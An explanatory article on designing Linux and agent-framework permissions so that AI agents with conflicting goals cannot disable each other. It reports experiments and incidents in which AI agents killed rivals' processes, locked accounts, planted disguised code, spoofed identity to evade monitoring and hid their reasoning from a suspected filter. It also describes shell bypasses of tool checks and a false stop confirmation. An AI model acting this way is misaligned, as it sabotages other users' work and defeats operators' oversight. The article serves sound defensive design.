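# Designing agent permissions so conflicting agents cannot disable each other

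## Accounts, permissions and capabilities

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may do what to which files, processes and devices. It dates from the first shared computers, where it kept users out of each other's work. The same mechanisms now have to contain AI agents. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell, the text interface in which administrators type commands. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Agents with conflicting goals may share a server, and in one experiment such agents killed each other's processes and locked each other's accounts. Permission design tries to prevent disabling actions, meaning anything one agent does that stops another from working, without relying on the agents' restraint.

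Suppose an operator tells three agents to rewrite the same backend, the server-side part of an application, one in Go, one in Rust and one in TypeScript. All three work on the same production server, the machine that customers use. A supervisor, a trusted program with no model in it, starts the agents and gives them their rights. The Go agent has a test server running as process 4127. If that process stopped, the Rust agent would have more memory and perhaps less competition. Whether the Rust agent can stop it depends on how the server handles such requests.

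### Processes, accounts and signals

A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process its own number, so two running copies of the same program have different numbers.

A user account is the identity a process runs under, which Linux stores as a number called the user ID. Accounts originally represented people, but every process has one. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs. If the supervisor starts all three agents from one account and does nothing further, every command they run will normally run under that account too.

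The administrator account, root, has user ID 0. In the traditional Unix scheme, root's processes bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page. An agent with full root powers can stop any process on the server and lock any account.

A signal is a short message that the kernel delivers to a process, often to end it. A program may ignore signals that request an orderly shutdown, but SIGKILL ends the process outright. Programs send signals through the `kill` system call. According to the Linux manual's *kill(2)* page, the sender must have either a special privilege or a user ID that matches the target's. (More precisely, the sender's real or effective user ID must equal the target's real or saved one. These IDs are usually the same, but they can differ because some programs switch accounts as they run.) Two processes under one account can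 therefore kill each other. If a program gives -1 instead of a process number, the kernel signals every process that the program may signal, except the sender and process 1, the first on the system. One such call from the Rust agent would end both rivals' processes and most of its own.

The rule made sense for the threat its designers had in mind. Jonathan Anderson, in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, observes that Unix security developed mainly to protect users from each other, whereas today's devices must protect a single user's applications from each other. The kernel treats three agents running under one account as the same user.

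### Two ways to decide a request

A small table can hold everything the server needs to know about who may do what. Levy (1984), in *Capability-Based Computer Systems*, uses this form, which he takes from the computer scientist Butler Lampson. For the three agents, a sensible version would be:

| | Process 4127 (Go) | Process 4390 (Rust) | Process 4415 (TypeScript) | Shared log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
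| Go agent | stop | – | – | read |
| Rust agent | – | stop | – | read |
| TypeScript agent | – | – | stop | read |
| Supervisor | stop | stop | stop | read, write |

An access control list is one column of the table, and the system keeps it with the object. The list for process 4127 contains the Go agent and the supervisor. A capability list is one row and belongs to the party that uses the objects. Each entry is a capability, an unforgeable reference that names one object and permits certain operations on it. Levy's sample list includes a capability to suspend, wake or delete a process. The system must keep programs from editing the bits of a capability, because a program that could edit them could give itself access to anything.

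Suppose the Rust agent asks the kernel to stop process 4127. Under a list, the agent sends the number, and the kernel finds the process and checks whether the caller is on that process's list. Linux doesn't store a list for each process, but the process's user ID serves as a list with one name, and root can also stop the process. If the Go and Rust agents share an account, the request succeeds.

Under capabilities, knowing the number does not let an agent act on a process. In seL4, a small kernel built around capabilities, a program suspends a thread by invoking a capability to that thread, which it identifies by a slot in its own capability list. seL4's *Capabilities* tutorial includes a program that tries to act through an empty slot, and the kernel returns an error. The Rust agent has no slot that leads to the Go agent's process, so it cannot identify that process in a request.

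*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that rows and columns hold the same facts at any given moment, but the two systems differ in how those facts can change. A list has to name its users, and names are hard to keep up to date when users keep appearing and vanishing. In practice, lists therefore name accounts, and Miller and colleagues knew of no list-based system that treated individual processes as separate parties. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, points out that this suits agents poorly, since they may exist for only seconds. The power to edit a list also tends to cover the whole list, so an agent that can add a helper can usually remove a rival.

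Lists make it easier to revoke access with certainty. Levy compares the two systems to ways of controlling a bank's safe deposit boxes. If the bank keeps a list of people who may open a box, the owner can have a name removed and be sure of the result. Keys are easier to lend, but the owner can't be sure that a friend who returns one hasn't copied it. Levy thinks lists are better where friends may later become enemies, which fits the three agents, though he adds that a system can combine both. Capability systems can also allow revocation if the owner hands out a reference to an intermediary, which the owner can later switch off.

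### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The account rule for signals is a case of ambient authority, which is power that a program has because of the account it runs under and can use without presenting a specific grant. Miller and colleagues define it as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and liken it to a building without keys, where doors open for the right people. The Rust agent supplies a process number, and its account authorizes the signal without the agent selecting a right to stop that particular process.

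Ordinary systems already contain the alternative. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates it with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two file names to the program `cp`, which opens the files itself and so must be able to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are references to open files. `cat` needs no other authority to do the job, but on a normal system it still has the rest of the user's authority.

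Excess authority of this kind can do damage even when the program that holds it isn't malicious. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, so they gave it permission to write files in its own system directory, which also held the company's billing file. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

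Hardy could find no faulty line in the code, which was correct until the staff added the licence. The obvious repairs did not work either. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. A special check for the billing file would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The staff added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two choices, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files.

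The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The staff had given it permission to write, the customer named the file, and nothing linked the permission to the file name. Hardy proposed giving the compiler one capability for the statistics file and having the customer supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to supply.

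A clean-up service on the three agents' server could fail in the same way. Suppose it runs as root and kills whatever process number an agent sends it, on the assumption that agents will report only their own hung jobs. If the Rust agent sent 4127, which is not its own process, the service would still kill that process. If the service required a capability to the process, the Rust agent would have none to give. Capabilities do not prevent every such mistake. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can still become a confused deputy if it tries each of its capabilities until one works, so it has to keep track of which capability it received for which purpose.

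### Permission and authority

The clean-up service also shows how a table of permissions can mislead a reviewer. The Rust agent's row has no entry for process 4127, but the agent can still end that process through the service. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly to the objects it can access, from authority, which covers every effect it can bring about, including effects that come through other programs. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a certain file, but he has the authority to read it because Alice has permission and sends him copies.

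An agent's permissions can be looked up, but its authority is harder to establish because it depends on how the programs between the agent and the process it might affect behave. A cautious reviewer can assume that every program will do anything its permissions allow, then trace every chain of permitted contact from one agent to another agent's process. According to Miller and Shapiro, this kind of bound on authority yields either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Reading the code of an intermediate program can turn a "maybe" into a "no", for instance if it shows that the clean-up service kills a process only at the request of the agent that started it.

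That works for conventional software, but not when the program in the middle is another agent, because nobody can predict a model's next action by reading its code. If the TypeScript agent is allowed to stop process 4127 and also takes messages from the Rust agent, it is prudent to assume that the Rust agent can stop the process too.

Rights also move between parties, and three terms cover most of what happens to them:

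- Delegation is passing a right one holds to another party.
- Attenuation is making a weaker right from a stronger one, with fewer operations, fewer objects or less time.
- Revocation is withdrawing a right after granting it.

Bucci and colleagues classify lending someone a password as impersonation rather than delegation, because the lender cannot cut off the borrower without changing the password for both, and the records do not show which of them acted. Agents that share an account have both problems from the start.

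### The component that checks

All of this assumes that something enforces the table. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The report gave three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. The system must always invoke it, and any program exempt from it becomes part of the security machinery and must meet the same standard. The mechanism must also be small enough for people to analyse and test it and be sure that the analysis and tests are complete, since otherwise they can't know that it works in all cases.

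The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Anderson's panel criticized a Honeywell operating system of the time partly because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The Linux kernel is far larger, so a designer who relies on it accepts some risk. Giving an agent root access is a clearer failure, because root can load new code into the kernel and so change the component that is supposed to check the agent. A line in the agent's prompt telling it to leave other agents' processes alone meets none of the three requirements. Bucci and colleagues note that agents interpret instructions loosely, particularly those that restrict them, and want policy kept separate from the prompt and enforced while the agent runs.

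### Three uses of the word "capability"

In the security sense, a capability pairs one object with the operations permitted on it. Miller and Shapiro trace this model to 1966, and FreeBSD's Capsicum, Google's Fuchsia and seL4 all draw on it. Two other uses of the word can mislead a reviewer.

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into units that it also calls capabilities, and a process can have some of them without the rest. CAP_KILL, for example, lets a process bypass the permission checks for sending signals, but it does not specify a target. An operator who grants it so that the Rust agent can stop one stuck job under another account also lets that agent stop process 4127. Miller and colleagues explain that the draft POSIX standard behind such flags has a fixed set of them, while files and processes come and go, so no flag can represent a right to a particular file or process.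 Some Linux capabilities are also very broad. The Linux manual says that CAP_SYS_ADMIN can plausibly be called "the new root". Linux capabilities are still useful for taking power away from a program that would otherwise run as root.

Agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, now use "capability gating", which means selecting the tools an agent sees. A framework might hide a tool called `stop_process` from the Rust agent but leave it a shell. The agent can then type `kill 4127`, and the kernel will still apply the account rule. Gating may make a disabling action less likely, and a framework that also rejects calls to hidden tools prevents the agent from using them, but neither measure reduces the authority of the remaining tools.

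## Listing the ways one agent can disable another

Before designers can deny agents the power to disable each other, they need a list of the ways one agent can disable another. Much of this list comes from an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, in which agents disabled each other although nobody had told them to fight. The rest comes from a few unplanned cases and the rules of Linux.

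### Anthropic's rival-migration experiment

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of one Claude model received incompatible tasks. Each instance ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having a model write and run software. A fourth virtual machine held a Python backend. The researchers told one agent to migrate this backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At the start, none of the agents knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

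Every model tested ended up in what Anthropic calls a "multiagent turf war". The agents soon treated interference with their work as deliberate and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts on the shared machine, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. Once, Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust backend report that it was the TypeScript one, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. A safeguard that relies on what a process reports about itself would fail against an agent that does this.

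Many runs ended when one agent shut the others out by locking their accounts, removing their administrator rights or blocking their logins over SSH, the usual protocol for remote access to a server. Anthropic quotes the reasoning of the model Mythos Preview: "Since I have root, I could revoke u2 and u3's sudo access". (`sudo` lets an approved user run commands as root.) The same passage describes the step as very aggressive and potentially harmful to real colleagues, and weighs it against an endless series of rival deployments that would make the production system unusable. Separate accounts did not prevent lockouts because the agents could also act as root.

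Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. It counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, and as settled by passivity if all but one agent stopped taking part. It counted a run as a truce if every agent agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs never settled.

Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unsettled, and dozens of runs with each were still unresolved after four hours. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), an article from a company that sells tools for checking AI-written code, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs were settled by force. These figures don't appear in Anthropic's text, but they fit its description. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce.

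That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because Anthropic classified each run by its final outcome. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic writes that Mythos-class models "often" lock out other agents before resolving a conflict productively, but gives no count. A reviewer would want to know how many runs included a lockout at any point, since customers would notice an hour's outage on a production server even if the agents later agreed to a truce.

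The truces varied. In many, the agents apologized in commit messages, the notes attached to code changes, then removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust agent noted in its reasoning that Rust would probably win and warned against appearing to pick favourable metrics. When Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents gave up their tasks.

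*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that the agents struck a bargain that cost two of the three users what they had asked for. Access rights on the server could not have prevented this, since the losing agents simply stopped. The commentary proposes keeping the authority to change a goal, and to accept the finished work, outside the agents' negotiations. An operator who wants that protection has to add it to the agents' permissions.

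### What the experiment can tell a permission designer

The lockouts depended on administrator rights. Under Linux's permission rules, an ordinary account cannot lock another account or remove another user's `sudo` access, so an agent without root would have failed at both.

Anthropic reports no version of the experiment in which it varied the agents' permissions, so it is unclear how the conflict would have gone without root. The agents might have asked a human for help sooner, or carried on with whatever they had left. The endless redeployment that worried Mythos Preview required only permission to deploy the backend, which each agent needed for its task. *The Agents Called a Truce* concludes that lockouts occurred because the environment put root "on the menu", and that a worker should not have `sudo`. This advice is sound for lockouts, but the experiment did not measure how much conflict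 would remain.

It also doesn't give a rate for real systems. The researchers created the contradictory tasks and granted root access, and the commentary argues that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. Each episode used three copies of a single Claude model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claude models.

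Anthropic cautions against expecting better models to solve the problem, despite the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5. It found that the ability to resolve conflicts did not simply improve with other abilities, and that models better at carrying out tasks "can take forceful actions more quickly". A design that depends on the agents choosing a truce also has no protection before the truce or in the remaining 2% of runs.

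### Cases that nobody staged

Anthropic writes that a behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the experiment, but it doesn't describe that incident. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a technical report released with the models in June 2026, describes a different one. Several Mythos 5 agents were working on mathematics problems, and a faulty set-up started some of them in the same directory, where they shared files, utilities and request limits. Many killed the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being killed themselves. Some gave new processes disguised names, launched decoys or ran background scripts that killed duplicates. Some also began to disguise their vocabulary because they wrongly believed that a keyword filter on their reasoning was ending their processes.

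Anthropic observed this only once, but it weakens the argument that conflict requires contradictory goals. These agents had compatible tasks, since one could solve its problem without stopping another from solving a different one. The shared directory and request limits were enough to cause conflict. If the machine followed the usual Linux rule for signals, the agents must also have shared an account or had some form of administrator power to kill each other.

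Agents can undo each other's work without hostility, using only write access to shared code. An engineering article from Anthropic describes agents that worked in parallel on getting software to compile. They did well while each had a separate test or project. When they all moved on to the Linux kernel, a single very large task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes.

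*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. Each had its own virtual machine, and most had email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. They had unrestricted shells, in some cases with `sudo`.

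One of the researchers asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret from its owner. Ash later revealed that a secret existed, but not what it was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email concerned. Ash had no tool for deleting email. Under continued pressure, it proposed resetting its whole local email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this, and approved it again when Ash asked for confirmation. Ash then reset the set-up and lost access to its mail, without properly checking whether the secret was gone.

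Ash had authority over that mailbox, and the researcher, who had none, misled Ash into using it. This made Ash a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote its owner's billing file. In this case a human misled the agent, but some of the agents shared a Discord server with other agents, and a rival agent could have sent the same messages even if each ran on a separate virtual machine.

Shapira and colleagues also report denial of service, uncontrolled use of resources and partial takeover of a system. They set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how common they are. Their setup departed from OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted parties message an agent directly. The agents rarely acted without human instructions, so the study offers little evidence about conflicts that agents start themselves.

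William Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), reviews three prominent cases from the preceding year, all of which involved improper coordination between agents rather than conflict. In one, OpenAI's agents used file names inside a compromised package manager, a system for distributing software, as a message board during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In another, instances of Mythos 5 used accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub that other agents had created. Anderson still expects conflict to become a problem, and suggests that overeager agents may clash even in settings meant to be cooperative. If agents can pass messages through file names, a designer can't assume that two agents without a chat channel are unable to ask each other for help.

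### The three agents and their server

Suppose the operator of the Go, Rust and TypeScript agents has set up the server much as Anthropic's researchers did, giving each agent its own account with `sudo` access. Anthropic's agents, however, ran on separate machines and connected to the shared one, so a rival that killed their processes there interrupted their work but left the agents themselves running. Here the agents run on the server itself, along with their shells and test programs, so a rival can kill an agent as well as interrupt its work.

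The old Python backend serves customers on port 8080. A port is a numbered address where a program receives network traffic, and normally only one program can listen on it at a time. To finish its task, each agent must have its own rewrite of the backend running on that port, so at most one agent can finish. The agents also share a code repository, a database, the machine's memory and disk, and a quota of requests to the model provider.

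The agents' needs do not conflict until that last step. The Rust agent needs to edit its own copy of the code, start and stop its own test server, and read the shared log. It does not need to touch process 4127, the Go agent's test server.

The supervisor runs under its own account, and the operating system must give that account the power to stop each agent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents built a game together, and the researchers told some groups that one agent was the chief executive and that the others should follow its assignments. The instruction made little difference to the results. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that this chief executive had no power to cancel work or manage budgets. Announcing a supervisor only in a prompt would likewise change little for the three agents.

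The operator is a small company whose staff gave the agents conflicting instructions by mistake. The staff can log in with their own administrator account, or through the hosting provider's console if remote login fails. Only they can decide which language the company wants, but permissions can ensure that all three agents are still working when they do.

### An inventory of disabling actions

Kevin Surace, chief executive of Token, says in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* that agents should never be able to expand their own permissions or disable another identity. This rule would cover the account lockouts in Anthropic's experiment. A reviewer's list also needs to include taking the port, filling the disk and overwriting a rival's code, which the rule would not cover because they leave the rival's identity intact.

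In the table, the Rust agent acts and the Go agent is its target. The middle column lists the least authority that would normally be enough for each action on Linux, and any alternatives. A credential is a secret, such as a password or key, that a program uses to prove its identity.

| Disabling action | Authority the Rust agent needs | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a process | The same account as the process, CAP_KILL or root | A restart brings back the program but not its unsaved work |
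| Locking an account | Root | Yes, another administrator can unlock it |
| Removing administrator rights | Root | Yes, if another administrator remains; otherwise through the console |
| Denying remote login | Root, to change the login service or firewall; the Go agent's account, to delete its login keys | Yes, from a session that is still open or from the console |
| Changing a credential | Root, write access to the stored credential, or control of the account that issued it | Usually, with a new credential, but every program that uses it needs the update |
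| Taking a port | Any account, if the port is free and its number is 1024 or higher; by default, root or a Linux capability for lower numbers | Yes, once someone stops the program that holds the port |
| Overwriting files | Write access to the file or, in most cases, to its directory | Only from a backup or version history |
| Altering an agent's instructions or memory | Write access to the files that the framework feeds to the model | The files, yes, from a copy; the agent's actions in the meantime, perhaps not |
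| Exhausting a shared resource | Ordinary use of the resource, without an effective limit | Capacity returns when the heavy use stops; lost time and money do not |
| Getting a third party to act | A way to reach a program, agent or person that has the authority | It depends on what the third party did |

Locking a Linux account usually disables its password, but programs already running under the account continue, and the agent may still be able to log in with an SSH key. The table lists account locks, login blocks and changed credentials separately because a reviewer who tests one learns little about the others.

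The permissions on a directory can matter more than those on the files in it. A program that can write to a Linux directory can normally delete a file there and put another in its place, even if it has no right to edit the original. If the three agents put their finished builds in one shared directory, each can replace the others' builds, even if the operator has protected the individual files.

The row on instructions is there because of how agent frameworks store them. In *Agents of Chaos*, each agent's operating instructions and long-term memory were text files in its workspace, and OpenClaw inserted its configuration files into the model's context on every turn. The agent could edit all of these files. If the Rust agent could write to the Go agent's files, it could tell the Go agent that the migration was cancelled. The Go agent's processes would keep running and its account would still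 work, so a monitor that checked only those would miss the problem.

An agent needs very little authority to take a port, but the port has to be free. The old backend holds port 8080 while it runs. Even if the Rust agent has no right to stop the backend, it can wait for a crash or a routine restart and start its own server first. The Go agent's server will then fail to start on that port with an "address in use" error.

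An agent can kill another agent's process without sending a signal, by using up a shared resource. When Linux runs out of memory, the kernel kills a process to free some, choosing largely by how much memory each process uses. Suppose the Rust agent starts a large build while the Go agent's test server, process 4127, is already using a lot of memory. The kernel may kill the server, even though the Rust agent has no rights over it and may not know it exists. Agents can exhaust request limits in a similar way. In one run of another Anthropic experiment, agents sent 2.4 million requests to a shared job queue, which accepted 117 jobs.

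The last row is the hardest to fill in because the Rust agent's own permissions don't provide enough information. Besides the clean-up service and the TypeScript agent, the candidates include the supervisor, which might act on a false report that process 4127 has hung, and the operator's staff, who might act on a misleading message. The reviewer has to find out what each will do on request and whether each checks who is asking.

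### Who can undo the damage

Someone can repair the damage in most rows, but often the Go agent can't. An agent that has lost its login cannot log in to restore it. In the Mythos runs that began with a lockout and ended in a truce, recovery came through the agents' own settlement. The operator of a production server needs a way to restore access that doesn't depend on such a settlement, but giving agents root access puts that at risk too. If the Rust agent can lock the Go agent's account, it can also lock the supervisor's account and the staff's administrator account. The company would then have to use the hosting provider's console to regain access.

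Repetition can make a reversible action permanent in practice. Restarting process 4127 takes a moment, but in Anthropic's experiment the agents' scripts kept searching for rival processes and killing them, so a restarted process would soon have been killed again. Whoever repairs the damage has to first identify the agent responsible and stop it. This is harder when agents disguise their code as a rival's, and an operator who trusted the name on the code might shut down the victim.

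Recovering overwritten files requires preparation. If the Go agent has committed its work to the repository and the Rust agent cannot rewrite the repository's history, the operator loses only the changes since the last commit. If the only copy was in the shared directory, the work is gone.

A reviewer can turn the inventory into a checklist by asking, for each row, whether each agent could take that action against either rival or the supervisor. With three agents, three targets for each and ten rows, there are ninety questions, but many have the same answer because the agents' accounts have the same rights. The reviewer hardly needs to ask them one by one on the server as the operator has set it up, because every agent can use `sudo` and can therefore kill the others' processes, lock their accounts, replace their files and do the same to the supervisor.

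## Auditing the authority that agent frameworks grant

Removing `sudo` from the three agents' accounts might not stop them from disabling each other, because an agent may have another way to do it. An audit has to find every way one agent can disable another. The framework's tool list shows few of them, since a single entry such as "shell" covers every program the agent's account can run.

### Starting from the account

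A reviewer can use four Linux commands to learn much of what an agent's account can do. `id` prints the account and its groups. `sudo -l` lists the commands that the account may run as root. `kill -0 4127` makes the kernel check whether the caller may signal the Go agent's test server, but sends no signal, so it is safe on a production machine. `find` with the `-writable` option lists the files and directories that the account can change.

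Some groups give their members administrator power even though the group's name doesn't suggest it. Members of the `docker` group control Docker, a service that runs programs in containers, which are environments with their own view of files and processes. Docker normally runs as root, so a member can start a container with the server's whole disk attached, then edit the server's list of accounts from inside it.

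The reviewer should run these commands through the agent's own shell tool, because the framework may sandbox that shell, limiting what its commands can reach. Anthropic gives similar advice to users of Claude Code, where commands that a user types at the shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox and so don't test it.

A check inside one tool is weak evidence of what the account behind it can do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested this on three coding agents that run in a terminal: Claude Code 2.1.289, OpenAI's Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Google's Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run took place in a fresh container without internet access, and all three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, to test whether the product would block an action regardless of what a model chose. In the others, the model chose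 the tool calls, with five runs per setting. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, so Li and colleagues claim only that they saw no exception.

In one test, each agent was asked to write a file outside its project directory. Gemini CLI's file tool refused, even in the mode that skips approval prompts, but its shell tool had no such check. When the model chose its own actions, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. A reviewer who had read only the file tool's code would have wrongly concluded that the agent could not write outside the directory. Codex CLI's default mode blocked the write because the operating system confines the command itself.

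### What carried over from operating systems

Li and colleagues also searched systematically for such gaps by taking 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looking for the counterpart of each in current agents. Only 11 carried over with essentially the same behaviour, and 65 were missing, including all six for limiting and accounting for resources. Another 26 existed in a weakened form, where protection depends on the model following instructions or on a check that another path bypasses. The remaining 14 worked differently enough that the usual reasoning about them no longer applies.

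Li and colleagues tested 25 of the 116 mechanisms. They based the other verdicts on documents and argument, relying on their own analysis for 84. The tests changed two verdicts, both from "missing" to "weakened". If testing changed the remaining verdicts at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be rated "missing".

The title exaggerates the problem for some systems. Ring 0 is the unrestricted processor mode in which the kernel runs, but an agent normally has the powers of the user who started it. If that user isn't an administrator, the kernel still protects other accounts. The map also covers protection inside one agent. The three agents on the example server are separate programs, so the operator can use the kernel's ordinary protections between them, including memory limits that the products don't offer. That would be harder if the operator had started all three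 as sub-agents, which one agent launches to do parts of its task.

### Sub-agents, stop commands and secrets

Li and colleagues tested every combination of the three products and three permission modes five times. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project if and only if its parent could. A script issued the tool calls, so the result reflects the products' design rather than a model's behavior. In an audit, anything the Rust agent can do to process 4127 therefore counts as something each of its sub-agents can do too.

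Of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, only Codex CLI stopped the right process when asked to stop a task. Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. Suppose the Rust agent has started a script that repeatedly kills the Go agent's server, as agents did in Anthropic's rival-migration experiment. A staff member who tells the Rust agent to stop the script may see a confirmation while the script keeps running, so staff need to check the server's process list instead.

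Processes under one account could also read each other's environment variables, the settings a program receives at startup, which often include passwords and keys. When the researchers asked for such a secret, the model printed it in all five runs under Codex CLI and four of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI, the model masked the secret every time, although the product did not prevent the read. An agent that obtained a rival's key for the model provider could use up the rival's request quota without touching its processes.

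In the mode without approvals, all three products could edit their own settings files. Li and colleagues did not test whether the products then adopted the changes. Even so, a reviewer should not count a restriction as tamper-proof if the agent can write to the file that contains it.

### Checking the tool but not its target

Developers who build their own agents often use a library to connect the model to its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of two such libraries, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three use capability gating, meaning that the developer decides which tools the agent sees. When the model requests a call, LangChain looks up the tool by name, normally checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool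 exists, then passes it the model's values.

By default, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit don't check whether the agent may use the particular values the model supplies. A developer can add human approval in LangChain or LlamaIndex, but neither library requires it. In Stripe's toolkit, the developer can restrict the kinds of operation, and the Stripe key sets further limits, but within those limits the toolkit passes on the amount and customer the model supplies.

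The audit's demonstration used LangChain and a simulated shop. A fixed output stood in for a model misled by hidden instructions. It contained a request to change the shop's payout account to one the attacker controlled, and LangChain made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same request through ScopeGate, a checker written for the study, which compared the account with a list of approved ones and blocked the request, so the tool never ran.

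ScopeGate allows a call only if the operator's policy includes the tool and approves the restricted values. Payments must also stay under a ceiling, and calls that require protection against accidental repeats must carry a trusted key. ScopeGate refuses the call if any error occurs. No part of the policy may come from a model's output, because text that misled the model could then also rewrite the policy. This avoids the confused deputy problem for the calls that ScopeGate checks.

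In tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to evade it and all 29 unauthorized calls that an attacking model produced over 40 rounds. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. The prepared attempts had exposed a fault in an earlier version, where the special value "not a number" bypassed the payment ceiling.

The audit concentrates on payments, and its single author also wrote the checker and chose its tests. Because the demonstration uses a fixed output, it shows what LangChain does with a bad request but not how often a model would make one. A companion benchmark gives some indication of that frequency. When hidden instructions were disguised as part of the task, 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

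For the three agents, the equivalent request is `stop_process` with the number 4127, which would pass a check on the argument's form because it is a valid integer. ScopeGate would need some adaptation, because its policy has to stay fixed throughout a conversation. A shop's few payout accounts rarely change, but the Rust agent starts new processes all day. The policy would need a rule such as "only processes this agent started", and a trusted component to keep track of them. Commands from the Rust agent's shell would have to go through the same check.

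### What sandboxes cover by default

A sandbox enforced by the operating system applies to a command and everything the command starts. How much this helps depends on the settings. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tried 16 attacks on four personal assistants: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a rewrite with more emphasis on security; Nanobot, a minimal version; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. They used the recommended settings where possible and turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which was off by default. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

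All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot, although several did not apply to IronClaw. OpenClaw, which had no sandbox by default, was the only framework that let an attacker overwrite the assistant's own program files. However, a sandbox around the assistant did not separate its users. On all four frameworks, one user could obtain another's session data, and on all but Nanobot, one user could tamper with another's data. Two rival agents using the same assistant could do the same to each other.

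The attacks came from other users or from malicious add-ons, so the case study doesn't measure how often agents attack each other. Most runs used one open-weight model. The researchers repeated the IronClaw attacks with two other models, and most of the attacks still worked.

Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had built-in sandboxes by October 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Agenten-Sandbox* (2026). But a built-in sandbox may be off by default. The defaults below come from the vendors' documentation, chiefly Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

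| Product | Sandbox | Where sandboxed commands can write | Who approves actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | The working directory, the user's temporary directory and any directories the user adds | In interactive terminal sessions, a second model |
| Codex CLI | On | The workspace, which includes temporary directories such as `/tmp` | The user, for actions that go beyond the sandbox |
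| Gemini CLI | Users enable it with a flag or setting | The project directory | The user |

The entry for Claude Code's approvals reflects a recent change. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, starting with version 2.1.283, a reviewing model handles approvals by default in interactive terminal sessions, instead of the user.

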